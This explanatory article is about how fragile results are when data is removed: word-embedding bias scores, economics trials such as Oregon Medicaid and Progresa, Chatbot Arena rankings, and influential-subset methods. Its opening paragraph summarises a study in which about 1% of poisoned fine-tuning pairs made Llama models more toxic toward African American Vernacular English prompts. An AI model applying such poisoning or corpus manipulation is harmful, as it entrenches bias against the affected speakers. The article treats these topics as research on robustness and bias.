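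In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) measured a social bias after adding text. They fine-tuned two small Llama models on ordinary instructions mixed with prompts in African American Vernacular English that were paired with toxic, stereotyped answers. When these pairs made up about 40 of roughly 4,000 examples (1%), the smaller model's answers to prompts in that dialect became markedly more toxic, while its answers to the same prompts in Standard American English changed comparatively little. The study measured bias by the toxicity of a model's answers, not the distance between word vectors, and the attacker needed access to the fine-tuning data.

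## How far the score moves by accident

People can change a bias score deliberately by deleting or adding chosen text, but the score also changes by accident. Training involves random choices, so the same corpus gives a slightly different score each time. Analysts choose word lists, formulas and vector sizes, and a different reasonable choice can give a different score. Corpora also gain and lose documents for reasons unrelated to bias, which can also move the score.

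### Chance in training

An analyst can fix the random seed so that the program makes the same random choices every time, but Du and colleagues point out that this only reproduces one chance result.

The science and arts score averaged 1.14 across the ten New York Times embeddings, about nine standard deviations above zero, so a different seed would almost never reverse it. The instruments and weapons score on Simple English Wikipedia averaged 0.108, with a standard deviation of 0.213. If such scores are normally distributed, about three runs in ten would give a negative score.

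Du and colleagues studied seed variation on a larger scale. They trained 192 embeddings, 32 skip-gram and 32 GloVe on each of three corpora. Two corpora came from Reddit forums about science and history, and the third from Wikipedia articles. They scored each target word w against 23 gender pairs, such as "father" and "mother", using three rules. In the formulas, m is the male word of the pair and f the female word.

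| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Difference of cosines | cos(w, m) − cos(w, f) |
| Relational inner product association (RIPA) | w · (m − f) / ‖m − f‖ |
| Neighbourhood bias metric (NBM) | male-leaning minus female-leaning words among the 100 nearest neighbours of w, divided by 100 |

The difference of cosines is the association that WEAT uses, with one word in each attribute list.

To measure consistency, Du and colleagues used the intraclass correlation (ICC). For one target word, the scores form a table with a row for each of the n gender pairs and a column for each of the k seeds:

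$$\text{ICC} = \frac{MS_R - MS_E}{MS_R + (k-1)MS_E + \frac{k}{n}(MS_C - MS_E)}$$

MS<sub>R</sub> measures the variation between rows, MS<sub>C</sub> the variation between columns, and MS<sub>E</sub> the remaining variation. The result is roughly the share of the variation that comes from the gender pairs rather than the seeds, and it equals 1 if changing the seed has no effect.

Most words had an ICC above 0.6 under all three rules. By convention, values between 0.5 and 0.75 are moderate and higher ones are good. With skip-gram on the Wikipedia articles, about one in 10,000 common words fell below 0.5, compared with one in 1,000 in the full vocabulary, which includes many rare words. The choice of algorithm accounted for 18% of the differences in consistency between words, and the choice of corpus for 1%.

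These figures describe single words, not the WEAT effect size. An ICC can also be low for a word with stable scores if those scores barely differ across the 23 gender pairs. The spread of the ten New York Times scores is therefore more direct evidence about WEAT.

### Scoring rules that correlate but disagree

Du and colleagues then compared the three scoring rules, using a version of the ICC with a column for each rule instead of each seed. Agreement was low for most words and most gender pairs, but the scores correlated strongly, at 0.923 between the difference of cosines and RIPA, 0.897 between the difference of cosines and NBM, and 0.836 between RIPA and NBM.

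The paper doesn't explain how both results can be true, but differences in scale could be one reason. If one rule always gave exactly ten times the score of another, their correlation would be 1, but their ICC would be low. For three rules with standard deviations s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub> and s<sub>3</sub> and correlations r<sub>12</sub>, r<sub>13</sub> and r<sub>23</sub>, this version of the ICC works out as

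$$\text{ICC} = \frac{r_{12}s_1s_2 + r_{13}s_1s_3 + r_{23}s_2s_3}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + s_3^2}$$

Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, measured the spread of scores from the same three rules on word2vec vectors trained on Google News. The standard deviations were 0.053 for the difference of cosines, 0.239 for RIPA and 0.431 for NBM. With those values, even perfectly correlated scores would have an ICC of only 0.56. With the correlations from Du and colleagues, the ICC would be 0.48, which counts as poor. This explanation works only if Du and colleagues compared the raw scores, and they don't report whether they rescaled the scores first.

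The ICC for a word covers that word's scores against 23 gender pairs, while the correlations appear to cover many words. "Nurse" could score as more female than "carpenter" under every rule, even if the gender pair that gives "nurse" its most female score differs from rule to rule.

The rules rank words similarly, but their scores aren't interchangeable, so a threshold for an acceptable score under one rule would mean little under another.

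### Other words and other vector sizes

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much the choice of gender pair matters. They scored 320 professions against ten pairs and recorded whether each profession leaned male or female. They measured agreement between the pairs with kappa, which is 0 when the pairs agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.45 for the difference of cosines, 0.42 for RIPA and 0.29 for NBM. With the first two, only about a quarter of the professions leaned the same way for all ten pairs. For example, "surgeon" had a male RIPA score with "she" and "he" but a female one with "woman" and "man". Changing the word's form could also reverse the lean. With "she" and "he", the difference of cosines was male for "surgeon" and female for "surgeons".

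Some of these reversals may be trivial, because a small change can reverse a score that is close to zero. But in 69% of cases, changing the pair moved a profession's difference of cosines by more than one standard deviation of that difference across a large general vocabulary.

Du and colleagues came to a milder conclusion about gender pairs. They found that the 23 pairs were mostly consistent with each other, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.7. Alpha estimates how reliable the combined score of several items is. If the n items vary equally and have an average correlation of r̄ with each other, it is

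$$\alpha = \frac{n\bar{r}}{1 + (n-1)\bar{r}}$$

With 23 pairs, an average correlation of 0.09 is enough for an alpha of 0.7. The pairs can therefore often give different results while their average stays fairly reliable. Each list in the science and arts test has eight words, and with eight items the average correlation would have to be 0.23 for the same alpha.

Published word lists can also have defects. In a survey of these lists, Antoniak and Mimno found that seven of 18 papers had reused them from earlier bias research. One published list of Black surnames and its white counterpart both included "Harris" and "Robinson", and WEAT could barely distinguish the two lists.

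The number of entries in each vector is another choice. Rai and Awekar (2024), in *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings*, trained word2vec and fastText embeddings on English Wikipedia in seven sizes, from 20 to 1,000 entries. FastText is related to word2vec but also learns from parts of words. The table gives the average WEAT score across the seven sizes, with the standard deviation in brackets.

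| Test | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| Science and arts, gender words | 1.26 (0.36) | −0.18 (0.27) |
| Maths and arts, gender words | 1.40 (0.49) | −0.19 (0.18) |
| Male and female names, career and family | 1.85 (0.04) | −0.49 (0.30) |

For word2vec, the science and arts score varied about three times as much as it did between seeds in the New York Times experiment. Rai and Awekar report only one training run per size, so their figure includes some seed variation. The career and family score may look stable because it is close to WEAT's maximum and cannot rise much further.

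Switching from word2vec to fastText reversed the average science and arts score without any change to the text. The two-page paper that reports this doesn't explain why, and it gives WEAT's range as −1 to 1, which its own results exceed. The reversal would need replication before anyone relied on it.

### Error bars for word vectors

Vallebueno and colleagues calculate how uncertain each GloVe vector is, given how little data there may be on a word. Their method, GloVe-V, uses the regression view of GloVe, in which the context vectors predict a word's log counts. The worse the fit and the fewer the neighbours, the less certain the word's position. The uncertainty of word i's vector is a table of variances and covariances:

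$$\Sigma_i = \sigma_i^2\left(\sum_{j} f(X_{ij})\,u_j u_j^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

The sum covers the neighbours of word i. σ<sub>i</sub>² is the weighted sum of the word's squared prediction errors, divided by the number of neighbours minus the number of entries in the vector. The matrix in brackets is half the word's Hessian block from the influence function. A vector is therefore least certain in the directions where the loss is flattest, which are also the directions where a given change in slope moves it furthest.

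In the earlier one-dimensional example, the vector for "astronomy" is 0.831 and the weighted squared errors add up to 0.0493. With three neighbours and one number to fit, σ² is 0.0493/2, or about 0.0247. Dividing by 0.931 gives a variance of 0.0265 and a standard error of 0.16. Removing the article moved the vector by 0.079, about half a standard error.

An analyst can get an interval for a bias score by drawing many sets of vectors from these distributions and scoring each set, or by using a quicker approximation based on the score's gradient. Vallebueno and colleagues did this for twentieth-century American texts. The score for career and family was higher than the scores for maths and arts (p < 0.001) and for science and arts (p = 0.11), but only the first difference was significant. They also estimated bias against Asian surnames separately for each decade and found no significant trend.

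The intervals treat the corpus, the training settings and the context vectors as fixed. To find out whether a score depends on a few articles, Vallebueno and colleagues recommend other tools, including the influence estimates from the New York Times experiment.

### Resampling the documents

Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, measured how much embeddings vary when the documents change at random. They used six small corpora, including a year of New York Times sports articles and opinions from two American appeals courts. They trained 150 embeddings for each combination of corpus and algorithm, using four algorithms: 50 on the documents in a fixed order, 50 on the documents in random order, and 50 on bootstrap samples of the documents.

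A bootstrap sample contains as many documents as the corpus, but each document is put back after it is drawn, so some appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. This changes the corpus far more than removing 0.07% of the articles does.

Which documents were included clearly mattered, while their order made little difference. In the opinions of one appeals court, the words closest to "pregnancy" included "viability" and "abortion" in one sample, and "incarceration" and "visit" in another. Across seven samples, no word was among the ten closest every time. Antoniak and Mimno found more variation in smaller corpora, in corpora with longer documents, and when they resampled whole documents rather than sentences. A defendant's name may appear often in one opinion and nowhere else, so a sample that leaves out that opinion also loses the name.

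They recommend averaging over about 20 bootstrap samples. They measured cosines and lists of neighbours, not WEAT scores. Their New York Times sports corpus had 8,786 articles, compared with 1.4 million in the full collection. *Analyzing the Surprising Variability in Word Embedding Stability Across Languages* (2020) reports that samples that share more text give more similar embeddings, so results from corpora of very different sizes are hard to compare.

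### Why a chosen set can do what chance can't

A score can be stable across seeds and random removals and still depend on a small set of articles. Changing the seed doesn't remove any articles, so the same influential ones affect every run. Random removals rarely take out many influential articles, and the effects of removing those few partly cancel out.

A random draw of 1,000 of the 1,412,846 New York Times articles contains, on average, 0.7 of the 1,000 articles that most raise the score. About half of such draws contain none. The chance of drawing ten or more is below one in 200 million, and even ten typical ones would change the score by only about 0.01.

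A simple model shows how much cancelling matters. Suppose that 1,000 articles each raise the score by 0.00114, another 1,000 each lower it by the same amount, and the rest have no effect. Removing all the score-raising articles lowers the score by 1,000 × 0.00114 = 1.14, to zero. In a bootstrap sample, each of the 2,000 influential articles may appear once, several times or not at all, almost independently of the others. The standard deviation of a sum of independent effects grows only with the square root of their number, so the score's standard deviation across bootstrap samples is √2,000 × 0.00114, or about 0.05.

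| Change | Typical effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Removing the 1,000 score-raising articles | 1.14 |
| Training with another seed (measured) | 0.124 |
| Resampling the whole corpus | 0.05 |
| Removing 10,000 random articles | 0.004 |
| Removing 1,000 random articles | 0.001 |

Apart from the seed variation, these results come from the model, and real articles differ much more in their effects. But the model explains why removing random sets of New York Times articles produced no significant change, since seed variation would hide an effect of 0.004. It also shows that a bootstrap interval around 1.14 could exclude zero by a wide margin even though removing 0.07% of the articles would bring the score to zero.

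### Removals that are neither random nor chosen for their effect

Most real changes to a corpus fall between random removals and the worst case. A publisher may withdraw its articles, or a developer may filter out a topic or delete duplicates. Nobody selects these documents for their effect on a bias score, but they resemble each other, so their removals may shift the score in the same direction.

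Suppose a filter removes 300 of the score-raising articles and 200 of the score-lowering ones. In the model, the score falls by 100 × 0.00114, or 0.11, about as much as it varies between seeds. If each of the 500 removed articles were equally likely to be of either type, the typical change would be only 0.025.

The list of influential New York Times articles suggests that such filters could move the score either way. Dropping obituaries would remove five of the 25 articles that raise the score most, and would probably lower it. Dropping health coverage would remove the articles about hormone therapy and probably raise the score. Dropping astronomy coverage would remove articles from both ends of the ranking, so some of the effects would cancel out. It would also make the word "astronomy" rarer, so its vector would depend more on the few articles that still used it.

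Deleting duplicates matters only if some texts have more copies than others. If every article appeared exactly twice, removing the copies would halve all the counts and lower every logarithm by the same amount, which GloVe's bias terms can absorb almost entirely. But removing the extra copies of one widely reprinted obituary would reduce the counts only for the word pairs in it. Antoniak and Mimno deleted duplicates before they began resampling, so their results don't show the effect of this step.

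The experiments described so far don't measure how these removals change a WEAT score. Brunet and colleagues removed either random articles or articles chosen for their effect, and Antoniak and Mimno resampled documents at random. The influence method could give a first estimate of the effect of removing a publisher's articles if they make up a small share of the corpus. An analyst could check the estimate by retraining the embeddings several times without those articles.

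## Dropping a few data points in economics and in chatbot rankings

Economists also lose data for reasons that aren't random. Survey teams can't find some households, other households refuse to answer, and some answers get garbled in processing. If a conclusion rests on a handful of households, it could depend on which ones the survey reached. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, measure this risk as the most a result could change if someone removed a small share of the data.

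### The most influential set

The most influential set for a given share of the data is the group of data points, no larger than that share, whose removal changes the result most. An analyst can also choose a change, such as a reversed sign or a loss of statistical significance, and look for the smallest share of the data whose removal produces it.

Finding the set exactly means trying every possible group. A sample of 400 has more than a billion groups of four, so at one second per analysis the search would take over 33 years. Broderick and colleagues use an approximation instead. They give each data point n a weight w<sub>n</sub>, which is 1 if the point is in the sample and 0 if it isn't, and treat the result φ as a function of all the weights:

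$$\phi(w) \approx \hat{\phi} + \sum_{n=1}^{N}(w_n - 1)\,\psi_n$$

Here φ̂ is the result on the full data, and ψ<sub>n</sub> is the point's influence score, the rate at which the result changes as the point's weight increases. The scores come from the same influence function that Brunet and colleagues adapted to newspaper articles. Removing a point changes the approximate result by −ψ<sub>n</sub>, and removing several points changes it by the sum of their separate effects. To choose which points to remove, the analyst fits the model once, computes a score for every point, sorts the scores, and picks the points with the largest scores in the chosen direction.

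The last step is to delete those points and rerun the original analysis, which doesn't use the approximation. If the sign reverses, removing that many points is enough to reverse it, however rough the method that picked them. Removing a different set of the same size might change the result even more, so the rerun gives a minimum for how sensitive the result is.

### Microcredit, Medicaid and cash transfers

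Broderick and colleagues applied the method to several well-known economics studies. The table shows how many observations they removed to reverse the sign of some estimates.

| Estimated effect | Estimate (standard error) | Removed | Share | After refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcredit in Mexico on household profit | −4.55 (5.88) | 1 | 0.006% | 0.40 |
| Oregon lottery on days unimpaired by poor health | 0.381 (0.162) | 74 | 0.34% | −0.013 |
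| Oregon lottery on not being in poor health | 0.029 (0.005) | 156 | 0.67% | −0.001 |
| Oregon lottery on being in good health | 0.039 (0.008) | 286 | 1.22% | −0.004 |
| Mexican cash transfers on better-off neighbours' consumption | 21.5 (9.4) | 30 | 0.70% | −0.6 |
| Mexican cash transfers on poor households' consumption | 33.9 (4.5) | 697 | 6.63% | −2.6 |

The microcredit study covered 16,561 households and tested whether better access to small loans raised their business profits. Based on one household's influence score, removing it would change the estimate from −4.55 to 0.40, and refitting without it gave 0.40. The original estimate was not statistically significant, so the change of sign doesn't contradict anything the study had established. But removing 15 households produced an estimate of 7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, which many readers would take as good evidence that microcredit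 works.

The original Oregon results had much stronger statistical support. In 2008 the state held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A year later, researchers compared the survey answers of about 23,700 people who had won or lost. Winners did better on all seven measures of health, in most cases with p-values well below 0.01. Removing less than 1% of the sample was enough to reverse the sign of the effect for six of the seven. For the number of days on which poor health didn't interfere with usual activities, removing 11 people made the effect statistically insignificant.

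The cash transfers came from Progresa, a programme that gave money to poor households in Mexican villages. The estimates in the table are for the last of three periods. The effect on the poor households was hard to overturn. Reversing its sign required removing 6.63% of the observations, and producing a significant effect in the opposite direction required removing 9.37%. Broderick and colleagues describe some results in their applications as robust to removing 5% and even 10% of the data. The effect on better-off neighbours was much more fragile, and removing three households made it lose significance.

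### A weak signal relative to noise

Broderick and colleagues explain these differences by comparing a signal with a noise level. The signal, Δ, is the distance the result has to move before the conclusion changes. For a sign reversal, that is the size of the estimate. The noise measures how widely the influence scores spread:

$$\hat{\sigma}_\psi = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(N\psi_n)^2}$$

According to the approximation, removing a share α of the data can change the conclusion if

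$$\frac{\Delta}{\hat{\sigma}_\psi} \le T_\alpha$$

where T<sub>α</sub> depends on the share and on the shape of the distribution of scores. For a share of 1%, it is 0.0266 if the scores follow a normal distribution, and it can never exceed √(α(1−α)), or about 0.0995.

The ordinary standard error is the same noise divided by √N. It shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, but the change an analyst can produce by removing 1% of the data does not.

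Suppose the participants in a job programme earn $2 a week more on average than before, and individual changes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $100. With 10,000 participants, the standard error is $1, so the estimate is two standard errors above zero. With a million participants, the standard error is $0.10, so the estimate is 20 standard errors above zero. In both cases, the 1% of participants with the largest gains earn almost $270 more on average. Without them, the average change is −$0.69. A larger sample makes the $2 average more certain, but $2 is still small compared with the differences between people.

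The ceiling on T<sub>α</sub> also gives a rule of thumb. If k is the number of points removed, then α = k/N, and multiplying the ceiling by √N converts it into standard errors:

$$\sqrt{N}\cdot\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)} = \sqrt{k(1-\alpha)} \approx \sqrt{k}$$

To a first approximation, removing k points can therefore move an estimate by at most √k standard errors. For 156 people in the Oregon study, the limit is about 12 standard errors. The estimated effect on not being in poor health was nearly six standard errors above zero. Most researchers would regard such a result as secure, but it was well within that limit.

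In the microcredit study, removing one household moved the estimate by 0.84 standard errors, close to the limit of 1 for a single point. It also cut the standard error from 5.88 to 3.19, so this household accounted for about 70% of the squared standard error. The most striking case in the paper is therefore the least typical, because the household must have been an extreme outlier.

Broderick and colleagues stress that sensitivity doesn't require outliers or a wrong model. They found the same sensitivity in simulated data that fitted their model perfectly. The Progresa researchers had already dropped better-off households with very high consumption, yet the estimate for the remaining better-off households was still fragile. Several of the Oregon outcomes are yes-or-no answers, which leave little room for extreme values.

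*Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) attributes more of the sensitivity to irregular data. It proves that, in ordinary linear regression, the extreme sensitivity found in several recent studies is exponentially unlikely if the data are well behaved. On the Progresa data and another economic dataset, robust regression, which gives unusual observations less weight, made the results substantially less sensitive. The two positions are compatible. In the job programme example, reversing the sign requires removing about 70 of 10,000 participants, which is less than 1% but a far larger share than one household in 16,561.

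A finding of no significant effect can be fragile too. In an Indian microcredit trial, removing a single household made a non-significant rise in profits significant. Broderick and colleagues show that, in a large enough sample, removing a fixed share of the data, however small, can overturn a non-significant result, because the standard error is tiny and the estimate only has to move about two standard errors from zero.

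### The New York Times score compared

The science and arts score was about nine standard deviations above zero, measured across random seeds, yet removing 0.07% of the articles reversed it. This resembles the Oregon results, where the usual measure of uncertainty was small but removing a small set of data points changed the sign. By the rule of thumb, removing 1,000 data points can move an estimate by up to 32 standard errors, so it could reverse a result nine standard errors above zero.

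But seed variation differs from sampling error because every seed uses the same corpus, whereas a standard error estimates how much a result would vary across new samples from the same population. An analyst could make the seed variation in the average score as small as desired by training more embeddings, but this wouldn't change the effect of removing the articles or the uncertainty about which articles the corpus happens to contain.

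Resampling the articles and retraining would give the closest counterpart to a standard error, but Brunet and colleagues did not do this. By the rule of thumb, removing 1,000 articles can't move the score by more than 32 standard errors, so if it moves the score by at least 1.14, the standard error should be at least 1.14/32, or about 0.036. This figure is rough because the rule assumes that the effects of removing different articles add up.

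The comparison is also imperfect because the households in a trial represent a wider population, such as people who might be offered a loan, while it is less clear what population the New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007 represent. If the question is only about those articles, there is no sampling error, and the score describes the full corpus even though it depends on a few articles.

### Two votes on Chatbot Arena

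Chatbot Arena is a website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests how much the site's leaderboard depends on individual votes. It uses a published set of 57,477 votes from a period when two versions of GPT-4 held the top two places.

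The site turns votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use for sports. Each model i has a score θ<sub>i</sub>, and the chance that it beats model j depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.1 raises the higher-scored model's chance to 52.5%. The fitting procedure chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. Surprising votes affect the scores most. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down nine times as hard as a win pushes it up.

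To test whether removing a few votes could change the top-ranked model, Huang and colleagues compared the leader with each other model, starting with the closest. For each pair, they computed every vote's influence on the difference between the two scores, removed the most influential votes and refitted the whole ranking. They tested the top three, five, ten and twenty the same way, looking for a model inside the group that could swap places with one outside it. Checking the top place and the top five took less than three minutes on a laptop.

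Removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, made the two GPT-4 versions swap places. In both votes, one of them had lost to a much lower-ranked model. One prompt asked for help making an installable Python package, and the other asked for C++ projects that a student could put on a CV. The researchers showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, a later model, which rated the GPT-4 answer as clearly more useful each time, so most users would probably have voted the other way.

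| Ranking | Who judged | Removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | match results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | people | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena (building web pages) | people | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (models with web search) | people | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
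| MT-bench | language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | match results | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench | people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Only the tennis ranking and the two MT-bench rankings kept their leader when the researchers searched for sets of up to 1% of the data whose removal would change it. MT-bench consists of 80 carefully written questions, and its human judges were mostly graduate students. Huang and colleagues think the questions and the expert judges explain its stability. But MT-bench also compares only six models, and the top two, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, came from different companies. They may have been further apart in score than two versions of GPT-4.

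Chatbot Arena's ranking was sensitive in large part because its top models were so close. Removing 1% of the votes at random changed the leader in 23 of 100 trials, whereas random removals didn't significantly change the New York Times score. When the researchers took out every vote involving the second-placed model, changing the leader required removing 38 votes. When they took out the second to fifth models, it required removing 63, still only about 0.1% of the total.

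Chatbot Arena also publishes a more cautious ranking based on bootstrap intervals. It places one model below another only if their intervals don't overlap, so several models can share first place. Removing 29 votes, or 0.05%, changed which models were in first place. Bootstrap intervals can't rule out such a reversal, whether the data points are votes or newspaper articles.

### Why ranking points one by one can miss the best set

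The approximation gives each data point a separate score and adds up the scores. This works well when each point affects the result independently, but it can fail when several similar points support the same result.

Take five points and fit a straight line through the origin. The slope is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x².

| Point | x | y | xy | x² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 (identical) | 3 | 3 | 9 each | 9 each |
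| B1 and B2 (identical) | 1 | 6 | 6 each | 1 each |
| C | 2 | −7 | −14 | 4 |

The full slope is 16/24, or 0.67. Suppose an analyst wants to make it negative by removing two points.

| Points removed | Slope predicted from influence scores | Slope after refit |
|---|---|---|
| one A | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| one B | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| both B | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| one A and one B | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| both A | 0.42 | −0.33 |

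Removing one B point changes the slope more than removing one A point, both in the influence scores' prediction and after refitting the line. Ranking the points by their individual influence therefore selects both B points, and removing them leaves the slope positive. Recomputing the scores after the first removal selects the same pair. Refitting the line for every possible next removal would select a B point and then an A point, leaving a slope of 0.07. Only removing both A points reverses the sign, even though the influence scores predict that this pair will have the smallest effect of the three.

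While one A point remains, it holds the line in place, because a point far from the origin has a strong pull on the slope. Once both have gone, little is left to resist the pull of C. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, call this amplification and give a formula for it. If c identical points each have leverage h, a measure of how strongly a point pulls the fitted line towards itself, the effect of removing all of them, divided by the effect of removing one, is

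$$\frac{c(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

In the example, each A point has a leverage of 9/24, or 0.375. The formula gives 2 × 0.625/0.25 = 5, which matches the result that removing both A points lowers the slope by 1.0, five times the 0.2 from removing one. Hu and colleagues also prove that removing two points together can have a smaller effect than removing just one of them, even when each has a large effect alone. They found that recomputing the scores after each removal often helps but doesn't guarantee finding the best set to remove.

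Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, solve the problem exactly for a single regression coefficient. The effect of removing a set S is a ratio:

$$\hat{\beta} - \hat{\beta}_{-S} = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} x_i r_i}{\sum_{i \notin S} x_i^2}$$

where r<sub>i</sub> is the distance of point i above the fitted line. A set can have a large effect because its points lie far from the line, which increases the numerator, or because little remains without them, which shrinks the denominator. The algorithm starts with a guess η for the largest possible ratio, gives each point the score x<sub>i</sub>r<sub>i</sub> + ηx<sub>i</sub>², and selects the k highest. It then replaces η with the ratio for that set and repeats these steps until the set stops changing.

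With η = 0, the algorithm selects both B points, whose ratio is 0.48. With η = 0.48, each A point scores 7.4 and each B point 5.8, so the algorithm switches to both A points. Their ratio is 1.0, and the next round selects them again. Trying every group would also work with five points, but trying every group of 10 out of 100 points would take about 200 days at a millionth of a second per group.

This exact method requires the effect to be such a ratio, and the WEAT score of a retrained embedding doesn't have that form. Other recent work improves the estimate instead. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for each pair of removed points, which is large when the two shift the model in similar directions. Its estimates tracked the results of retraining substantially better than simple sums did in all six combinations of dataset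 and model tested. Rubinstein and Hopkins proved that, for a simple kind of logistic regression, a Newton step is significantly more accurate than an influence function when the model has far more parameters than there are removed points.

Removing newspaper articles together can also have a larger effect than the sum of removing each one alone. Suppose "astronomy" and "she" have a co-occurrence count of 10, and two articles contribute 4 each. Removing either article lowers the logarithm of the count by 0.51, but removing both lowers it by 1.61, more than three times as much. GloVe's weighting function offsets part of this effect. Brunet and colleagues chose which articles to remove by ranking them on their individual effects, so a better search might find a set of fewer than 1,000 articles whose removal reverses the score.

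### What a refit can prove

If a result reverses when it is recomputed without a few data points, it is fragile, even if the influence scores used to choose those points were inaccurate. Huang and colleagues confirmed their reversal this way, by removing the two votes and recomputing the ranking. The sets that their method selected changed the leader in all nine rankings. The evidence for the New York Times score is slightly less direct because each retraining also varies by chance, so the reversal is measured as an average over several runs.

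An unsuccessful search proves much less than a successful one, because the method may have missed a smaller or better set. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which also applies to the rankings they found stable. Dropping 92 votes is enough to change the leader on MT-bench, but nobody has shown that dropping 50 would not be. The 6.63% for poor households in Progresa is likewise the share that one search found, and the true minimum could be lower.

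The approximation can also be badly wrong. Broderick and colleagues fitted a more complex model to all seven microcredit trials and tried to reduce its estimate of how much the effects differ between countries by removing data. The estimate was −3.1 on a logarithmic scale, and the approximation predicted that removing 0.5% of the data would lower it to −5.0. When they refitted the model without that data, the estimate instead rose to −1.6.

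Proving that a result is robust requires a method that accounts for every possible set of removed data points, such as the exact algorithm of Konrad and Kuschnig or a mathematical upper limit on the change. Both exist for some forms of linear regression. For a bias score on a GloVe embedding, an analyst can show fragility by finding a small set of documents whose removal reverses the score, but cannot yet prove robustness and can report only that a search for such a set failed.

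### Would any result fail this test?

One objection is that every result depends on the evidence for it. If an analyst removes the people who benefited most from a treatment, the treatment will naturally look worse. The job programme in the example raised average income by $2, and the results for the other 99% of participants don't contradict that.

Broderick and colleagues accept much of this. They don't call fragile results invalid or advise researchers to discard them, and they recommend reporting the new measure alongside standard errors. They worry about applying a result elsewhere. A policymaker wants to know what microcredit would do for other people, in another place or a later year, and those people will always differ somewhat from the people studied. If a slightly different sample could have given the opposite answer, the result is less reliable for predicting what would happen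 to them.

They add that a policymaker may not care about the average. In a farming trial, the total harvest matters, even if one plant produces all of it. But if a loan programme raises average profit by making one household rich while the others become destitute, most people would call it a failure. A standard error can't reveal this, but looking at the influential households can.

The reply is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show how likely a reversal is. A new population won't usually lack exactly the people who most favoured the original result. The size of the removal set is still informative, since it differs by a factor of almost ten between the effect on Progresa's poor households and the effect on their neighbours.

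Whether a set counts as small is partly a matter of judgement. Every dataset has a most influential set, and its effect will look large because the analyst searched for the largest effect. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) therefore works out how much influence such a set should have by chance, so analysts can test whether the observed influence is excessive. The paper applies the test to a disputed finding in economics about the benefits of bad geography, to measurements of sparrows, and to datasets for studying fairness in machine learning.

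## Whether a lower score means a less biased system

Someone could delete the 1,000 articles that most raise the science and arts score either to repair the embedding or to manipulate it. Brunet and colleagues mention both uses, including selectively pruning the corpus to "manipulate the word embedding's bias". The deleted articles and the retrained vectors are the same whatever the motive, so a reader can't tell from the new score which was intended.

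Evidence from outside the score can show whether a system has become less biased. If it has, the change should also appear in words and measures that weren't used to choose which articles to remove. For example, if the embedding now associates science less with men, words like "biology" and "laboratory" should have moved along with the eight science words on the list, and a program that uses the vectors should treat men and women more equally. The score should also stop near zero, but it did not when 10,000 articles that raised it were removed.

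### Reweighting documents for one test at a time

McGovern attempted a repair by reweighting documents instead of deleting them. This lowered the score on both of the tests that Brunet and colleagues had used:

| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and arts | 0.577 | 0.461 | −20% |
| Instruments and weapons | 1.04 | 0.964 | −7% |

The paper doesn't report how much its ten trials varied. If they varied as much as the Wikipedia embeddings of Brunet and colleagues did, the two falls would be about 1.7 and 0.8 standard errors, too little to rule out chance. The comparison would be more precise if each "before" and "after" came from the same training run.

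McGovern takes the unchanged analogy accuracy as a sign that the method affects only the offending vectors. That is true almost by construction, because the method replaces only the vectors of the test's own words. Out of a vocabulary of 44,806, these are 32 words for science and arts and 100 for instruments and weapons. Most analogy questions involve none of them. The vector for "biology", which is not a test word, is also exactly what it was before.

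Another weakness McGovern names is that an analyst has to repeat the procedure for every WEAT. An analyst who lowers the science and arts score is not targeting associations with careers or mathematics, or any association that nobody has written a word list for.

### Gender information that survives debiasing

Many debiasing methods edit the vectors instead of the text. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two of them. One, by Bolukbasi and colleagues, subtracts each neutral word's component along the gender direction that their bias measure uses. If g is a vector of length 1 in the gender direction, the vector v of a neutral word becomes

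$$v' = v - (v \cdot g)\,g$$

The other method, GN-GloVe, changes GloVe's loss so that gender information collects in the last number of each vector, which users can then drop.

Both methods work well by their own definition of bias, which is a word's position along the gender direction. But subtracting one direction hardly changes how neutral words relate to each other. For two words v and u,

$$v' \cdot u' = v \cdot u - (v \cdot g)(u \cdot g)$$

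Suppose the vectors for "nurse" and "receptionist" have length 1, a cosine of 0.60, and a component of −0.3 each along the gender direction g, on the female side. Subtracting those components lowers the vectors' dot product to 0.60 − 0.09 = 0.51 and each squared length to 0.91, so the new cosine is 0.51/0.91 ≈ 0.56. "Nurse" no longer has a component along g, but "receptionist" is still a close neighbour.

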